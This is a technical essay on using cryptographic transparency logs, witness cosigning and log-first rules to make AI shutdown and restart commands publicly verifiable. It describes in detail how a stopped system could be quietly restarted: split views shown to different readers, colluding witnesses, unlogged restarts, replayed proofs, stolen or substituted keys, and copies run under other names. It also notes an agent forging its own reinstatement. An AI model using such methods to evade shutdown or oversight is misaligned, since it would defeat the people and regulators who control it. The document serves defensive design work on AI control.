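Crosby and Wallach assume that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash (a collision), and that the log operator may be completely dishonest. Their security property, historical consistency, applies when a valid consistency proof links two signed heads. If a reader gets a valid inclusion proof for position 4 under each head, both proofs must lead to the same entry. So if two readers' heads are linked in this way, the operator can't show one reader Monday's stop command and the other a different entry in its place.

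The cryptographic guarantees also depend on assumptions about people. At least one auditor must be incorruptible, readers must pass on the heads they receive, and whoever submits an entry must follow the procedure correctly. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular head can tamper freely with the entries it covers, so every head needs some chance of being audited. Publishing a stop log doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. The assumption about submitters is also harder to rely on than in an ordinary business log, since the submitter might be the company that wants to hide a restart.

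*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) proves four theorems about Certificate Transparency. The proofs treat log entries as arbitrary strings, so the results apply equally to a log of stop commands that uses the same construction.

| Who tries to cheat | What the theorem rules out | Example in a stop log |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Two different lists of entries under one tree head | Giving the regulator and a supplier different lists when they hold the same head |
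| Operator | A valid inclusion proof for an entry missing from the list | Proving a resume command to the cloud provider that is absent from the monitor's copy under the same head |
| Operator | A valid consistency proof between heads when the newer list does not begin with the older one | Dropping Monday's stop command |
| Monitor | Convincing evidence that an honest operator broke its promise to add an entry | Framing the operator for losing a stop command |

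The three theorems about the operator require only that nobody can find a collision in the hash function. The theorem about the monitor also requires unforgeable signatures, because a monitor who could forge the operator's signature could invent a promise the operator never made.

The proofs show that any successful cheat would reveal a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. If an operator found two different lists of eight entries with the same root, one could compare the two trees from the top, where they agree, and follow a branch that leads to a difference. At some point on that branch, two different inputs must give the same hash. Dowling and colleagues give procedures for finding the collision, and the number of hash calculations needed grows at most with the square of the list's length. Cheating is therefore about as hard as finding a collision in the hash function,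 and nobody has publicly come close to doing that for SHA-256.

Their analysis also closes a gap in Crosby's earlier results, which assumed that each root came from a real list of entries. The 2016 theorems hold even if a dishonest operator signs a root without having any such list. They still assume that all readers eventually share the signed heads they have seen. Dowling and colleagues leave open how long this takes when an attacker controls part of the network.

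### How an operator shows two versions

Readers who do not share heads can fall victim to a split view. Suppose the log operator is colluding with the company, and the company's cloud provider refuses to restart the agents until it sees a logged resume command. The fraud could go like this:

1. On Tuesday night the log has six entries, and every reader has the same signed tree head.
2. On Wednesday the operator makes two copies. It adds a resume command to one and a routine key change to the other.
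3. The operator signs a head of size 7 for each copy.
4. The cloud provider receives the head that covers the resume command, with valid inclusion and consistency proofs, and restarts the agents.
5. The regulator, the insurer and the suppliers receive the other head, also with a valid consistency proof, and find no resume command.
6. From then on the operator has to maintain both versions and remember which one each reader has seen, because no valid consistency proof can link a head from one to a later head from the other.

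This is a quiet restart that gets past an honest gatekeeper. It does not contradict any of the theorems, because the readers hold different heads and every proof a reader receives is correct for the head that reader holds.

The cloud provider and the regulator will discover the fraud as soon as they compare their log heads. Both heads are for a log of size 7 and carry the same operator's signature, but their roots differ. The technical specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from ever signing two heads that no consistency proof can connect, so the only innocent explanations are a software fault or a stolen key.

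### Comparing tree heads

Cryptographers use the term "gossip" for readers exchanging signed heads. Dowling and colleagues describe three forms of it for Certificate Transparency. Browsers can return the receipts they have collected to the websites concerned, browsers and auditors can exchange tree heads through websites, or a browser can report everything to an auditor it trusts. The last method is the most direct but reveals which sites a person visits.

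Gossip would be easier in a stop log, because a regulator, an insurer and a few suppliers could email each other their latest heads. An operator can also publish the head where everyone sees it. Crosby and Wallach mention Surety, a commercial timestamping service that printed its latest hash in a newspaper once a week. A weekly notice would be too slow to prevent a restart between issues, but it would make two versions of the log hard to maintain for long.

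Gossip protects the enforcement point less than any other reader. If the enforcement point is in the stopped company's data centre, the company controls its network connection and can block anyone else's heads. The enforcement point may also act on a false head before gossip delivers a conflicting one.

### Witnesses

With witness cosigning, the comparison happens before anyone relies on the head. The operator sends each new head to a group of witnesses, and readers reject any head without enough countersignatures. An enforcement point that already has the witnesses' public keys can check the countersignatures offline.

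A witness needs to store little more than the size and root of the last head it countersigned. Under the specification *tlog witness*, the operator sends the new head with a consistency proof from that size. If the proof fails, the witness must refuse to countersign. If the size has not changed, the witness must check that the root has not changed either. A witness that receives a properly signed but inconsistent head may keep the request as possible evidence of fraud.

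One countersignature shows only that the witness that signed has not seen a conflicting version of the log. The operator could have shown another version to someone else, so *tlog cosignature*, a companion specification, recommends that readers require a quorum of witnesses.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) makes the case for large-scale witness cosigning. It assumes that the authority may be malicious, some witnesses may collude with it, and the attacker may control the reader's entire internet connection. If at most f witnesses are dishonest and a reader demands f + 1 countersignatures, at least one honest witness must have seen the statement. An attacker with a stolen signing key then has to show the forged statement to an honest witness, which makes the key less useful for attacking in secret.

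Their system, CoSi, combines many countersignatures into one. Each witness i has a secret number xᵢ and a public key G^xᵢ, where G is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover x from G^x. To sign a statement S:

1. Each witness picks a fresh random number vᵢ and sends G^vᵢ. The authority multiplies all of these to get V.
2. The authority computes c = H(V ‖ S) and sends c to the witnesses.
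3. Each witness returns rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the authority adds these up to get r.

The signature is the pair (c, r). A reader multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X and computes G^r · X^c. The terms containing c cancel, leaving V, and the reader checks that hashing V with S gives c. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them, and the reader leaves their keys out of X.

In tests, Syta and colleagues collected countersignatures from about 8,000 witnesses in two seconds, with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds. The combined signature was under 100 bytes when nearly all the witnesses took part. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency log server required changing 315 lines of code. These figures show that the number of witnesses need not be a technical obstacle, but cryptographers have since found attacks on this way of combining signatures when a witness takes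 part in many signing rounds at once. A stop log wouldn't need to combine signatures, since Syta and colleagues consider separate ones practical for tens of witnesses and perhaps a few hundred. Today's public witnesses sign separately.

### How many witnesses have to collude

Ruling out a split view is a stronger guarantee than showing that a statement was seen, and it requires a different threshold. Suppose there are n witnesses, d of them dishonest, and readers require k countersignatures. A dishonest witness will countersign both versions of the log, while an honest one will countersign only the version it saw first. The two versions can therefore collect at most 2d + (n − d) = n + d countersignatures in total. The operator needs k for each version, so a split view is possible only if n + d is at least 2k, which means d must be at least 2k − n.

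If readers require countersignatures from 5 of 8 witnesses, two dishonest witnesses are enough for an operator to get two different versions of the log accepted. The operator shows one version to three of the honest witnesses and the other to the remaining three. The two dishonest witnesses sign both, so each version gets five countersignatures. At least seven of the eight witnesses must be honest to prevent this. Möller uses this case on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source logging project, to warn that five honest witnesses do not make a 5-of-8 rule safe.

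Raising k makes a split view harder but also makes it easier for witnesses to block the log, since only n − k + 1 of them need to refuse to sign.

| Countersignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals needed to block the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 of 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 4 |

Möller calculates that a log can withstand both attacks from the same number of dishonest witnesses only if k is more than two-thirds of n. The smallest group that can do this and still lose a member has four witnesses, with three countersignatures required. Syta and colleagues state the same limit in terms of f, the number of dishonest witnesses to be tolerated. The log needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses, and readers must require 2f + 1 countersignatures.

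A log with a lower threshold still has some protection. In the 5-of-8 example, an operator would need five dishonest witnesses to hide a resume command from every honest one. If only two are dishonest, different honest witnesses will have signed each version, and they will expose the fraud if they publish the heads they countersign, as Syta and colleagues recommend. But the agents may have been running for some time by then.

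The arithmetic also assumes that all readers rely on the same witnesses. If the cloud provider trusts one group of witnesses and the regulator trusts another, the operator can show each group a different version of the log, even if every witness is honest.

Witnesses do not stop an operator from delaying what a monitor sees. Sigsum (2021) describes an attack in which the attacker controls all of a monitor's network contacts. The witnesses have countersigned six successive heads, but the monitor receives only the first three, or keeps receiving the third. Everything it sees is genuine, but it misses the entry it was looking for. Sigsum's countersignatures now include the time, so a monitor can insist on a recent one. In the example of the three hundred agents, a monitor would have to treat a day-old head as an alarm, because the company needed only a day.

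### Public witnesses in 2025 and 2026

In practice, finding enough independent witnesses is harder than the cryptography. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first ready-made set of rules for production use. The rules list two logs, run by Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, and three witnesses, run by those two companies and a third, Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent. Rudberg acknowledges this weakness and expects later versions to reduce it.

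Three witnesses are also one fewer than the four Möller gives as the minimum for any redundancy. If the log requires two countersignatures, one dishonest witness can support a split view, but if it requires all three, one outage can halt the log. With a common parent, the three may also act as a single witness if somebody puts pressure on that parent. Sigsum's current users include the developers of the encryption tool age, who use it to log signatures on their software releases. The stakes would be higher for a stop log, particularly if the stop authority were a government that could give orders to witnesses in its own country.

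Other organisations run witnesses mostly for testing. Google offers development and staging witnesses (staging is the last step before production) and says it is still preparing its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the service is fairly likely to run into bugs and that its monitoring does not page anyone when the service fails. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, runs a staging witness and a testing witness, and promises to support the latter until December 2029. All three take logs from shared lists kept by the Witness Network project, so a new log can apply to many witnesses at once.

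The operator of a stop log could therefore start experimenting with independent witnesses now, adding little to the witnesses' workload, but could not yet rely on them to approve a restart at any hour. If an enforcement point requires countersignatures before it accepts a resume command, a witness outage keeps even a harmless system switched off.

### What no proof covers

Even with perfect witnesses, the log can contain only what somebody submits. If the operator issues a receipt for an entry and then leaves the entry out, the receipt and a later signed head are evidence of the omission. If the operator refuses to issue a receipt, the submitter has no evidence and has to try another log. If the company restarts its agents without submitting anything, no receipt exists to show that an entry is missing, and witnesses have no reason to refuse the log's signed head.

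Dowling and colleagues leave the question of whether every certificate gets logged outside their model, since no theory can force a certificate authority to log one. The pressure to do so comes from browsers. Zhang also treats completeness as separate from integrity. Zhang's prototype records every action that an agent takes through a central program, so the record is complete only if that program keeps running and records faithfully. The prototype does not defend against someone with full control of the computer, who can stop the program and rebuild the log.

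The tree can prove a narrower kind of completeness. Crosby and Wallach show how to mark entries and carry the marks up the tree, so that a reader can verify that a search returned every marked entry. The operator of a log covering many companies could use this to prove that it had given a supplier every logged resume command for one system. The proof would not cover restarts that nobody logged.

Entries can also be false. A signature shows that someone used a particular key, but that person may have stolen it or signed under pressure, and the stated reason may be an excuse. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses check whatever they can check quickly and automatically. Witnesses to a stop log might check whether the key used to sign a resume command was valid at the time, but they could not check the signer's motives.

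The cryptography can partly establish when a command was signed, but not when the agents stopped. An entry covered by Tuesday's countersigned head must have existed by Tuesday, so a company can't go back on Thursday and insert a stop command for Monday. The log does not by itself show that an entry is recent, because someone could have signed it weeks before submitting it. Requiring each command to include the hash of the latest tree head would fix that, since nobody could have known the hash in advance.

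The log's proofs apply to its statements about machines, not to the machines themselves, so a valid stop or resume command may have had no effect. Special hardware could sign reports of what a machine is running, but Crosby and Wallach point out that its security then depends on protecting it from an attacker with complete physical access, which the company that owns the data centre has. All eight entries in the company's log could pass every check, and the supplier's order from Wednesday could still be genuine.

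## Rules for logging stops, resumes and key changes

The enforcement point could act on any command with a valid signature and leave the logging for later, or it could wait for proof that the command is already public. This choice determines whether anyone could have restarted the three hundred agents on Wednesday without the suppliers finding out. Stops and resumes need different rules because usually only a resume can be safely delayed.

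### An asymmetric rule

Under an asymmetric rule, a stop command takes effect as soon as the enforcement point has checked its signature, and the enforcement point must log the command within a fixed time, such as ten minutes. A resume command takes effect only when the enforcement point has an inclusion proof for it under a signed tree head that enough witnesses have countersigned. In this form, the rule is an inference from related designs, not a published standard. The argument for it is based on comparing what happens when the log fails.

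| State of the log | Stop, logged first | Stop, logged afterwards | Resume, logged first | Resume, logged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down for a day | A harmful system runs for another day | The system stops, and the public learns of it a day late | A harmless system stays off for a day | The system runs for a day before outsiders know |
| Slow by 20 minutes | Harm continues for 20 minutes | The entry is 20 minutes late | The restart is 20 minutes late | Outsiders are 20 minutes behind |
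| Under attack | An attacker can keep a harmful system running by blocking the log | An attacker can delay news of the stop | An attacker can keep the system off | An attacker can block the log and restart the system unseen |

The asymmetric rule combines the two middle columns, so every failure of the log leaves the system off.

Keeping an AI system off can cause harm. If a hospital uses one to direct ambulances, an attacker could wait for a routine stop and then flood the log with traffic so that nobody can restart the system. The attacker wouldn't need to sign any command to keep it off. This attack is harder if the enforcement point accepts proofs from any of several logs and requires a quorum of witnesses instead of all of them.

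The hospital may also need an emergency resume, signed jointly by several people, that takes effect before it reaches the log. To keep this from becoming routine, the enforcement point could allow only one emergency resume per stop and shut the system down again after an hour unless an inclusion proof has arrived. People with enough keys could still run the system for that hour without outsiders knowing.

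A stop authority that ordered a halt to hurt a competitor might never log it. If the log accepts a signed command from anyone who holds a copy, the stopped company can log the halt itself. The enforcement point can also reject any resume command that doesn't name the log entry of the stop it lifts, so that nobody can lift an unlogged stop.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, similarly distinguishes halting from resuming. An AI agent halts without anyone's signature when its monitoring detects a lasting fault, but it resumes only when a registered person has signed the decision. It recovers from brief faults automatically, without a signature. Of 3,812 simulated halts, 2,012 ended in automatic recovery and 1,800 in a signed decision, although a program with a preset policy stood in for the person. A public log would fill up with brief interruptions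 if it recorded every halt, so it should probably cover only the stops that somebody ordered and the halts that don't end in automatic recovery.

The closest published counterpart to the rule for resumes is a rule for disclosing private data. It comes from CORDE, a system that Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues built for AI agents that run inside protected hardware (*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, 2026). Before an agent sends anything derived from a user's data to an outside service, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that the user can read, and "if the system cannot commit the declaration, it must not perform the disclosure."

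When Shiina and colleagues deliberately made the ledger fail, the corresponding messages did not go out. In a benchmark of 723 tasks, all 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a ledger entry one to one. Each entry took 43 milliseconds on average, and tasks took 0.44% longer. These results show that software can enforce a log-first rule with little delay while it is working normally. They are weaker evidence that it can do so against a hostile owner, because Shiina and colleagues assume that nobody can break into the protected hardware and that the provider will not cheat in ways users could detect.

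### Proofs, receipts and replays

A receipt is only a promise to log an entry. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), a notice from the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, reports that important logs have failed several times to add entries in time. The usual 24-hour limit would be too long for a resume command, since the agents could run for a day before the command had to appear in the log. Let's Encrypt's newer logs issue a receipt only once the entry is in the tree, which adds a short wait but removes the gap between receipt and logging. A stop log would have far fewer entries and could easily do the same.

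Another weakness of an inclusion proof is that it never expires. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda points out that a proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest entry on its subject. The company's log contains a genuine resume command from the end of the monthly test, and someone could present it again on Wednesday with a valid proof. If every resume command names the stop it lifts, the enforcement point can detect that this one belongs to the test and refuse it.

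The enforcement point has to remember that Monday's stop is in force. In *Giving State to the Stateless*, Kaptchuk, Green and Miers describe how a computer's owner can feed its secure chip an old copy of the chip's saved data. A copy from Sunday, when the agents were allowed to run, could erase the enforcement point's record of the stop. If the chip has no trusted clock and can reach the log only through the owner's computer, the owner can also show it the log as it stood on Sunday.

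As one remedy, the enforcement point can treat the agents as stopped whenever it starts up, and send the log a fresh random number. The log signs a reply containing that number and the log's current size. Shiina and colleagues' ledger does much the same for users who ask for their records. The owner can block the reply, but can't substitute an old one because it would contain the wrong number.

### Making publication a condition of using a power

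The enforcement point's check is useful only if nobody can skip it. Cryptographers have studied the same problem in police access to encrypted messages. Many proposals give an authority a master key, and someone who steals or misuses that key may leave no trace. Kaptchuk, in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, argues that such a key should be mathematically unusable unless the audit trail exists.

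Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, show how to do this for messages that people send after a warrant takes effect:

1. The police ask a judge for a warrant, and the judge approves it.
2. To activate the warrant, the police post an encrypted form of it on a public ledger, with some information about it and a proof that it complies with a policy fixed in advance, such as a limit on the number of targets.
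3. Before sending a message, each phone fetches the latest post. It encrypts the message once for the recipient and once using the post.
4. The police can open the second copy only if the posted warrant covers that message.

The phones enforce the posting requirement. If the police don't post a warrant, no phone encrypts anything to it, so the warrant opens nothing, even if the judge and the police conspire. Green and colleagues stress that abuse remains possible, but the system lets people detect it and replace the keys.

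Access to messages sent before the warrant is much harder to provide. The sender would have to encrypt each message so that a future proof of publication can decrypt it. This requires extractable witness encryption, which is unlikely to exist in its general form. Green and colleagues prove that any system with this kind of access could be used to build this encryption for a related, narrower problem, so a cleverer design can't simply avoid the need for it.

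A company that already has a working copy of a model is like police who already have a master key, since no later rule about publication can take the copy away. But a developer could deliver the model encrypted and have the decryption key released only after someone logs a resume command. CORDE protects saved conversations in a similar way. Its ledger holds the encryption key and gives it only to verified software that reports to the same ledger. Encrypted delivery might work for a company that rents its model, if the protected hardware erases the key at every stop, but it would not restrain the developer, who has the original.

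A secure chip can also be programmed not to continue until its host computer posts a message on a public ledger and returns a proof, as in the design of Kaptchuk and colleagues. The chip can't force the host to post anything, but if the host doesn't post a resume command, the agents stay off, which is the right way to fail. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to website logins, so that an attacker who takes over a user's device can't log in without leaving evidence in a log.

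Some enforcement points will be too old or too slow to check a proof that a command was logged. In those cases, the device holding the signing key can check it instead. *TKey sign-if-logged pre-release* (Möller, 2026) presents a tool for a small USB security device whose key signs only data that is already in a Sigsum log with enough countersignatures. The user signs a file with an ordinary key, submits it to the log, and passes the resulting proof to the device. The device checks the proof, which takes 20 seconds or more, and then produces a standard signature. An old industrial controller that accepted only this key for resume commands would follow the log-first rule without having to check the proof itself.

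The device derives its signing key from its own secret, its program, the list of people allowed to submit entries and the rules about witnesses. Changing any of these produces a different key, so nobody can quietly relax the rules and keep signing with the same key. However, Möller notes that the device can't prove to outsiders that it holds a given key. A regulator would have to watch the company set up the device or trust the company's account of the setup.

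The enforcement point's software needs the same protection, because an update could remove the check. The library *boot-transparency* can verify proof that software was logged as a machine starts, with or without a network connection. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), users' devices can require an inclusion proof before they accept a server's software, so anyone who watches the log can list every version that a device could accept.

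### A worked timeline

Suppose a cloud provider runs the enforcement point for the three hundred agents, the log has four witnesses, and a resume command needs countersignatures from three of them. Nobody changes a key that week. The times are invented, but the delays are realistic. Valsorda reports that collecting countersignatures from two of three public witnesses takes less than a second.

| Time | What happens | What the public log shows |
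|---|---|---|
| Monday 21:14:00 | The head of security signs a stop command and sends it to the enforcement point | Nothing |
| 21:14:01 | The enforcement point checks the signature and starts shutting down the agents | Nothing |
| 21:14:30 | The last agent stops; the enforcement point submits the command, but the log is down | Nothing |
| 21:21:30 | The log recovers and adds the stop command | The stop, seven and a half minutes after the order |
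| Wednesday 02:10:00 | Someone sends the enforcement point a resume command with a valid signature from the head of operations but no inclusion proof | The stop |
| 02:10:01 | The enforcement point refuses it and reports the refusal to the log | The stop |
| 02:10:03 | The log adds the report | The stop and a refused resume command |
| 02:16:00 | The same person tries the resume command from the monthly test, with a valid proof; the enforcement point refuses because it names a different stop | The stop and a refused resume command, soon followed by a second |
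| Thursday 08:00:00 | The head of operations signs a resume command that names Monday's stop, and submits it to the log | The stop and two refusals |
| 08:00:02 | The log adds the command and collects three countersignatures | The resume command |
| 08:00:25 | The enforcement point finishes checking the proof and starts the agents | The resume command |

The stop was public within the ten-minute limit despite the outage, and the resume command was public 23 seconds before the agents started. The head of operations can also see from the refusals that somebody else may have the key. The log has to mark refusals as a separate type of entry, or that person could use the log's proof of the refused command as permission to resume.

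The person could have got past the enforcement point on Wednesday by submitting the first command to the log, but everyone could then have seen that command. If a supplier has a genuine order from that day and the log has no resume command, the agents ran without the enforcement point's permission.

### Five kinds of quiet restart

| Quiet restart | What exposes or blocks it | What remains open |
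|---|---|---|
| Someone keeps a signed resume command out of the log | The enforcement point refuses a command without an inclusion proof | The company may control the enforcement point |
| Someone who controls the machines restarts them without a command | Evidence from outside the log, such as the supplier's order | Nearly everything, if no such evidence exists |
| The same model runs under another name or in another place | A stop command that covers every copy, and hosts that check for it | Altered copies, and hosts that check nothing |
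| The log operator shows a split view | Witnesses and the comparison of signed tree heads | Collusion by enough witnesses |
| The resume command is public but nobody reads it | A monitor | Everything, until somebody looks |

The log-first rule works best against a signed command that someone keeps out of the log. If an independent party runs the enforcement point, the rule both exposes the attempted restart and prevents it, but a company that runs its own enforcement point can remove the check.

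Someone who controls the machines can restart the agents without a command. The log still helps a little, because it makes other evidence easier to interpret. Without the rule, a supplier who receives an order from the agents on Wednesday can't tell whether somebody restarted them properly but hasn't announced it. The rule makes such an order contradict the log, which gives the regulator a reason to inspect. Measurements of the machines' power use could provide similar evidence.

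Every hour, the enforcement point could also publish a signed statement that the agents are still off. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018), a design for programs that run in protected hardware, includes similar periodic signed messages. Because an administrator could erase locally stored messages, the paper advises recording critical events, such as every restart of the protected program, in a ledger that nobody can erase. A missing statement would be a warning sign, but the hourly statements cover only the machines that the enforcement point can monitor.

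Copies are harder to handle because a stop command has to identify what it stops. In June, a stop for Fable 5 alone would have left the same underlying model running as Mythos 5. Identifying the model by a hash of its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) would cover exact copies under any name. But a little further training changes the hash, and the copy may be in another country with a host that never checks the log. A stop command could instead cover a model and everything derived from it. Investigators would then have to decide whether a particular system was derived from the model, because comparing hashes can't show that.

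Readers and monitors don't need the same number of countersignatures to guard against a split view. In Valsorda's example, readers accept a tree head with countersignatures from 3 of 10 witness operators, and monitors periodically receive countersignatures from at least 8. Any group of three and any group of eight share at least one operator, so a split view would require at least one operator to countersign both versions. In a stop log, this would let the enforcement point act when most witnesses are offline, while the monitors, which can take longer, wait for more countersignatures.

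The drawback is that the monitors discover a split view only after the restart, and one dishonest operator in the overlap can hide it. If the enforcement point required five countersignatures instead of three, the overlap would contain at least three operators, and all of them would have to cheat to hide a split view.

The device that holds the log's signing key can also make a split view harder. *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) describes a prototype that stores the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only if it receives a valid consistency proof. An intruder who takes over the log's server then can't use the key to sign two versions of the log, but someone with physical access who can copy and restore the device's memory still could.

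The cryptography doesn't help if nobody reads the entries, and Valsorda calls logs "useless without monitoring". The enforcement point could require a signed acknowledgement from a named monitor, such as a regulator's duty officer, before it accepts a resume command. That would guarantee at least one reader, but it would also let the monitor block a restart by not answering. Delaying every restart for an hour after its entry is published would give readers time to object, but it achieves nothing if nobody reads the entry.

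### Key changes

None of these checks helps if an impostor's key is on the list of valid keys. In the company's log, entry 5 replaces the head of operations' key on Tuesday, and entry 6 is Thursday's resume command, signed with the new key. If an intruder had made the replacement, the resume command would still be public, name the right stop and have enough countersignatures, so the enforcement point would restart the agents. A monitor would see nothing wrong with entry 6. The head of operations could tell that the new key was false, but only by reading entry 5.

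The enforcement point therefore has to take its list of keys from the log and accept only keys with an inclusion proof. Otherwise the intruder could edit the list directly, and the log would have no entry 5. In Fernandez's design, changing the list requires the same kind of signed decision as resuming, and the operator can require several people to sign. With two signatures required, the software rejected all 2,000 simulated attempts to approve a decision with one stolen key. But Fernandez keeps the records in a local file, chained with a secret key, so outsiders would not see a change to the list.

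Messaging apps provide a precedent for publishing key changes. When two people exchange encrypted messages, the app usually gets each person's public key from the company's server. A dishonest or hacked server could hand out a false key and read the messages. Key transparency puts the keys in a log that users or their apps can check. Apple, WhatsApp and Signal have all deployed it, according to Valsorda. When a user submits a new key to Valsorda's own small key server, the server adds it to the log and waits for publication before storing it for others to look up. If the logging fails, the key does not change. Users can list every key the server has ever logged for their address.

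The precedent works well in one respect, because the person named in an entry can best tell whether it is false. A stop log might have a dozen key holders, and each could check the whole list in a minute. But Valsorda's server starts using a new key as soon as it has logged and stored it, so a false key works until the person it is listed under notices. That delay may be tolerable for a key server, but a few hours might be too long for an AI system that somebody stopped because it was dangerous.

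A public waiting period would close that gap. If new keys became valid 72 hours after they appeared in the log, a key added at 10:00 on Tuesday could not sign a resume command until 10:00 on Friday, and the enforcement point would reject Thursday's resume command. The head of operations would have three days to notice entry 5 and cancel it with the old key. Even over a weekend, the wait would include a full working day, since a key added at 18:00 on Friday would become valid at 18:00 on Monday. The enforcement point could measure the period by the times in the witnesses' countersignatures, so that nobody could shorten it by resetting a clock.

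The delay before a key change takes effect should depend on the change. Removing a resume key makes the system harder to restart, so it can take effect immediately. Removing a stop key should take effect only after a delay, because it makes the system harder to halt and an intruder might do it before causing trouble.

| Key change | When it takes effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a resume key | After the waiting period | A new employee can't restart the system for three days |
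| Remove a resume key | At once | If it was the last one, nobody can restart the system for three days |
| Add a stop key | After the waiting period | Existing keys have to cover any emergency in the meantime |
| Remove a stop key | After the waiting period | A thief can go on stopping the system for three days |

The waiting period is most disruptive when somebody steals a key. If the company has only one resume key, it must cancel that key at once and leave its agents off for three days until the replacement becomes valid. It can avoid this by registering spare keys in advance and locking them away, as Möller suggests for people who submit entries to the log. The spares need protection too, because each can authorize the same commands as the key it would replace.

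A stolen stop key endangers safety less than a stolen resume key, but the thief could repeatedly shut down the company's business until the key's removal takes effect. The company could shorten the wait by letting, for example, four of its five key holders approve an immediate key change. However, anyone who stole or extorted four signatures could then install a new resume key and use it the same night. People reading the log would see both the key change and the restart, but too late to prevent them.

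## Draft standards and prototypes for AI systems

No published design for AI systems appears to combine a requirement to log restarts before they take effect with logged key changes and independent witnesses. The closest to a standard is the AGTP Transparency Log Protocol (AGTP-LOG), which has separate entries for suspending and reinstating an agent.

### AGTP-LOG

Hood published the latest version on 26 May 2026 as an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. The IETF's status page lists Hood's draft as an individual submission with no IETF backing. The draft expired on 27 November, and there appears to be no later version.

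AGTP stands for Agent Transfer Protocol, a proposed way for AI agents to identify themselves and send requests. A governance platform registers each agent by signing a founding document, and the hash of that document is the agent's permanent identifier. The platform also runs the log, which must accept five types of entry:

| Entry | Command that triggers it | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|
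| agent-genesis-issued | ACTIVATE | It receives its identity |
| agent-lifecycle-suspended | DEACTIVATE | It stops being active |
| agent-lifecycle-reinstated | REINSTATE | It becomes active again |
| agent-lifecycle-deprecated | DEPRECATE | It enters a "deprecated" state |
| agent-genesis-revoked | REVOKE | It loses its identity for good |

Every entry contains the agent's identifier, the platform's address, the time and the platform's signature. Entries for suspension and reinstatement add a free-text reason written by the platform, the agent's state before and after, the entry's position in the log and the log's previous size. They have no field for the person or authority that gave the order, and a reinstatement doesn't have to name the suspension it ends. If Anthropic had used this format in June, the log could have named the Commerce Department only in the free-text reason.

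The log answers each submission with a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof and a signed tree head, which show that the entry is already in the log. Anyone who has the agent's identifier and the log's address is supposed to be able to get the receipt. But the request must include the hash of the entry, and Hood defines no request for listing or downloading entries. A supplier could therefore confirm a reinstatement it had been told about, but could not use the log's interface to discover others. The server that hosts an agent keeps a separate list of the agent's suspensions and reinstatements, which readers can query, but the server's operator controls that list.

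The platform logs each command after it has finished. This suits a stop, but the asymmetric rule would require a resume command to be public before it took effect. Under version 02 of the draft, AGTP's SUSPEND command, which pauses an agent within a session, does not trigger a suspension entry. A platform could therefore pause an agent this way and let it continue without having to log either step.

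Hood's main security claim is "Audited party cannot forge own trail." The claim is reasonable if the audited party is the agent, because the platform signs the entries with a key the agent doesn't have. A misbehaving agent therefore can't invent a reinstatement or delete a suspension without breaking into the platform.

The claim fails if the audited party is the platform, because the platform suspends and reinstates the agents, signs the entries about them and runs the log. The draft bars everyone else from submitting entries. If the company with three hundred agents were its own governance platform, it could restart them on Wednesday without logging it, and the suppliers could not add the missing entry. Hood acknowledges that a compromised operator could refuse valid entries, backdate others or show different readers different versions of the log (a split view), and recommends witnesses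 and independent monitors as a defence. But the draft leaves the rules for both to a future version, along with the procedure for replacing the log operator's key. Even with those rules, witnesses would reliably catch only the split view, since they can't countersign an entry that the platform never made.

Other drafts divide the roles differently. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft that expired in October, the agent's operator issues the records and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the log. In *Agent Record* (2026), another individual submission that the IETF hosts but has not endorsed, agents issue the records and registries keep them. Either arrangement would make it harder for the company to rewrite the log, though the company could still leave out a restart.

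AGTP-LOG also contains a circular dependency that an implementer would have to fix. The platform must log a new agent's founding document under the agent's identifier, put the receipt into the document, and then compute the identifier by hashing the document. The platform therefore needs the identifier to get the receipt, and needs the receipt to compute the identifier. Leaving the receipt out of the hash would fix this. Hood reports no test of the log.

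### The Accountability Proof Block

AGTP-LOG does not record who decided that an agent could run again. Fernandez's Accountability Proof Block is a signed record of exactly that, and the software requires one before an agent resumes after a lasting fault. It has two parts:

- The software fills in the evidence block: a hash of the agent's approved baseline, a measure of how far its behaviour has drifted, the time, a unique event number, a hash of its activity up to the halt, and the cause.
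- A registered keyholder fills in the decision block: the keyholder's identity, the decision, the reason and the scope. The decision can be to resume, to refuse, or to recalibrate, which covers changes to the baseline and to the list of keyholders.

The keyholder signs both parts together, so the signature no longer matches if anyone changes either of them afterwards.

Fernandez considers five kinds of attacker. The block is meant to defeat an outsider, an intruder in the agent's software who has no keyholder's key, someone who reuses an old block, and someone who alters a block in transit. The fifth, an attacker who has obtained a keyholder's key, is out of scope. Requiring several signatures helps against a single stolen key, but a thief with enough keys could restart the agents, and the record would show valid signatures from the keyholders whose keys were stolen. The design doesn't prevent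 a keyholder from making a bad decision, though it makes it hard for the keyholder to deny having made it.

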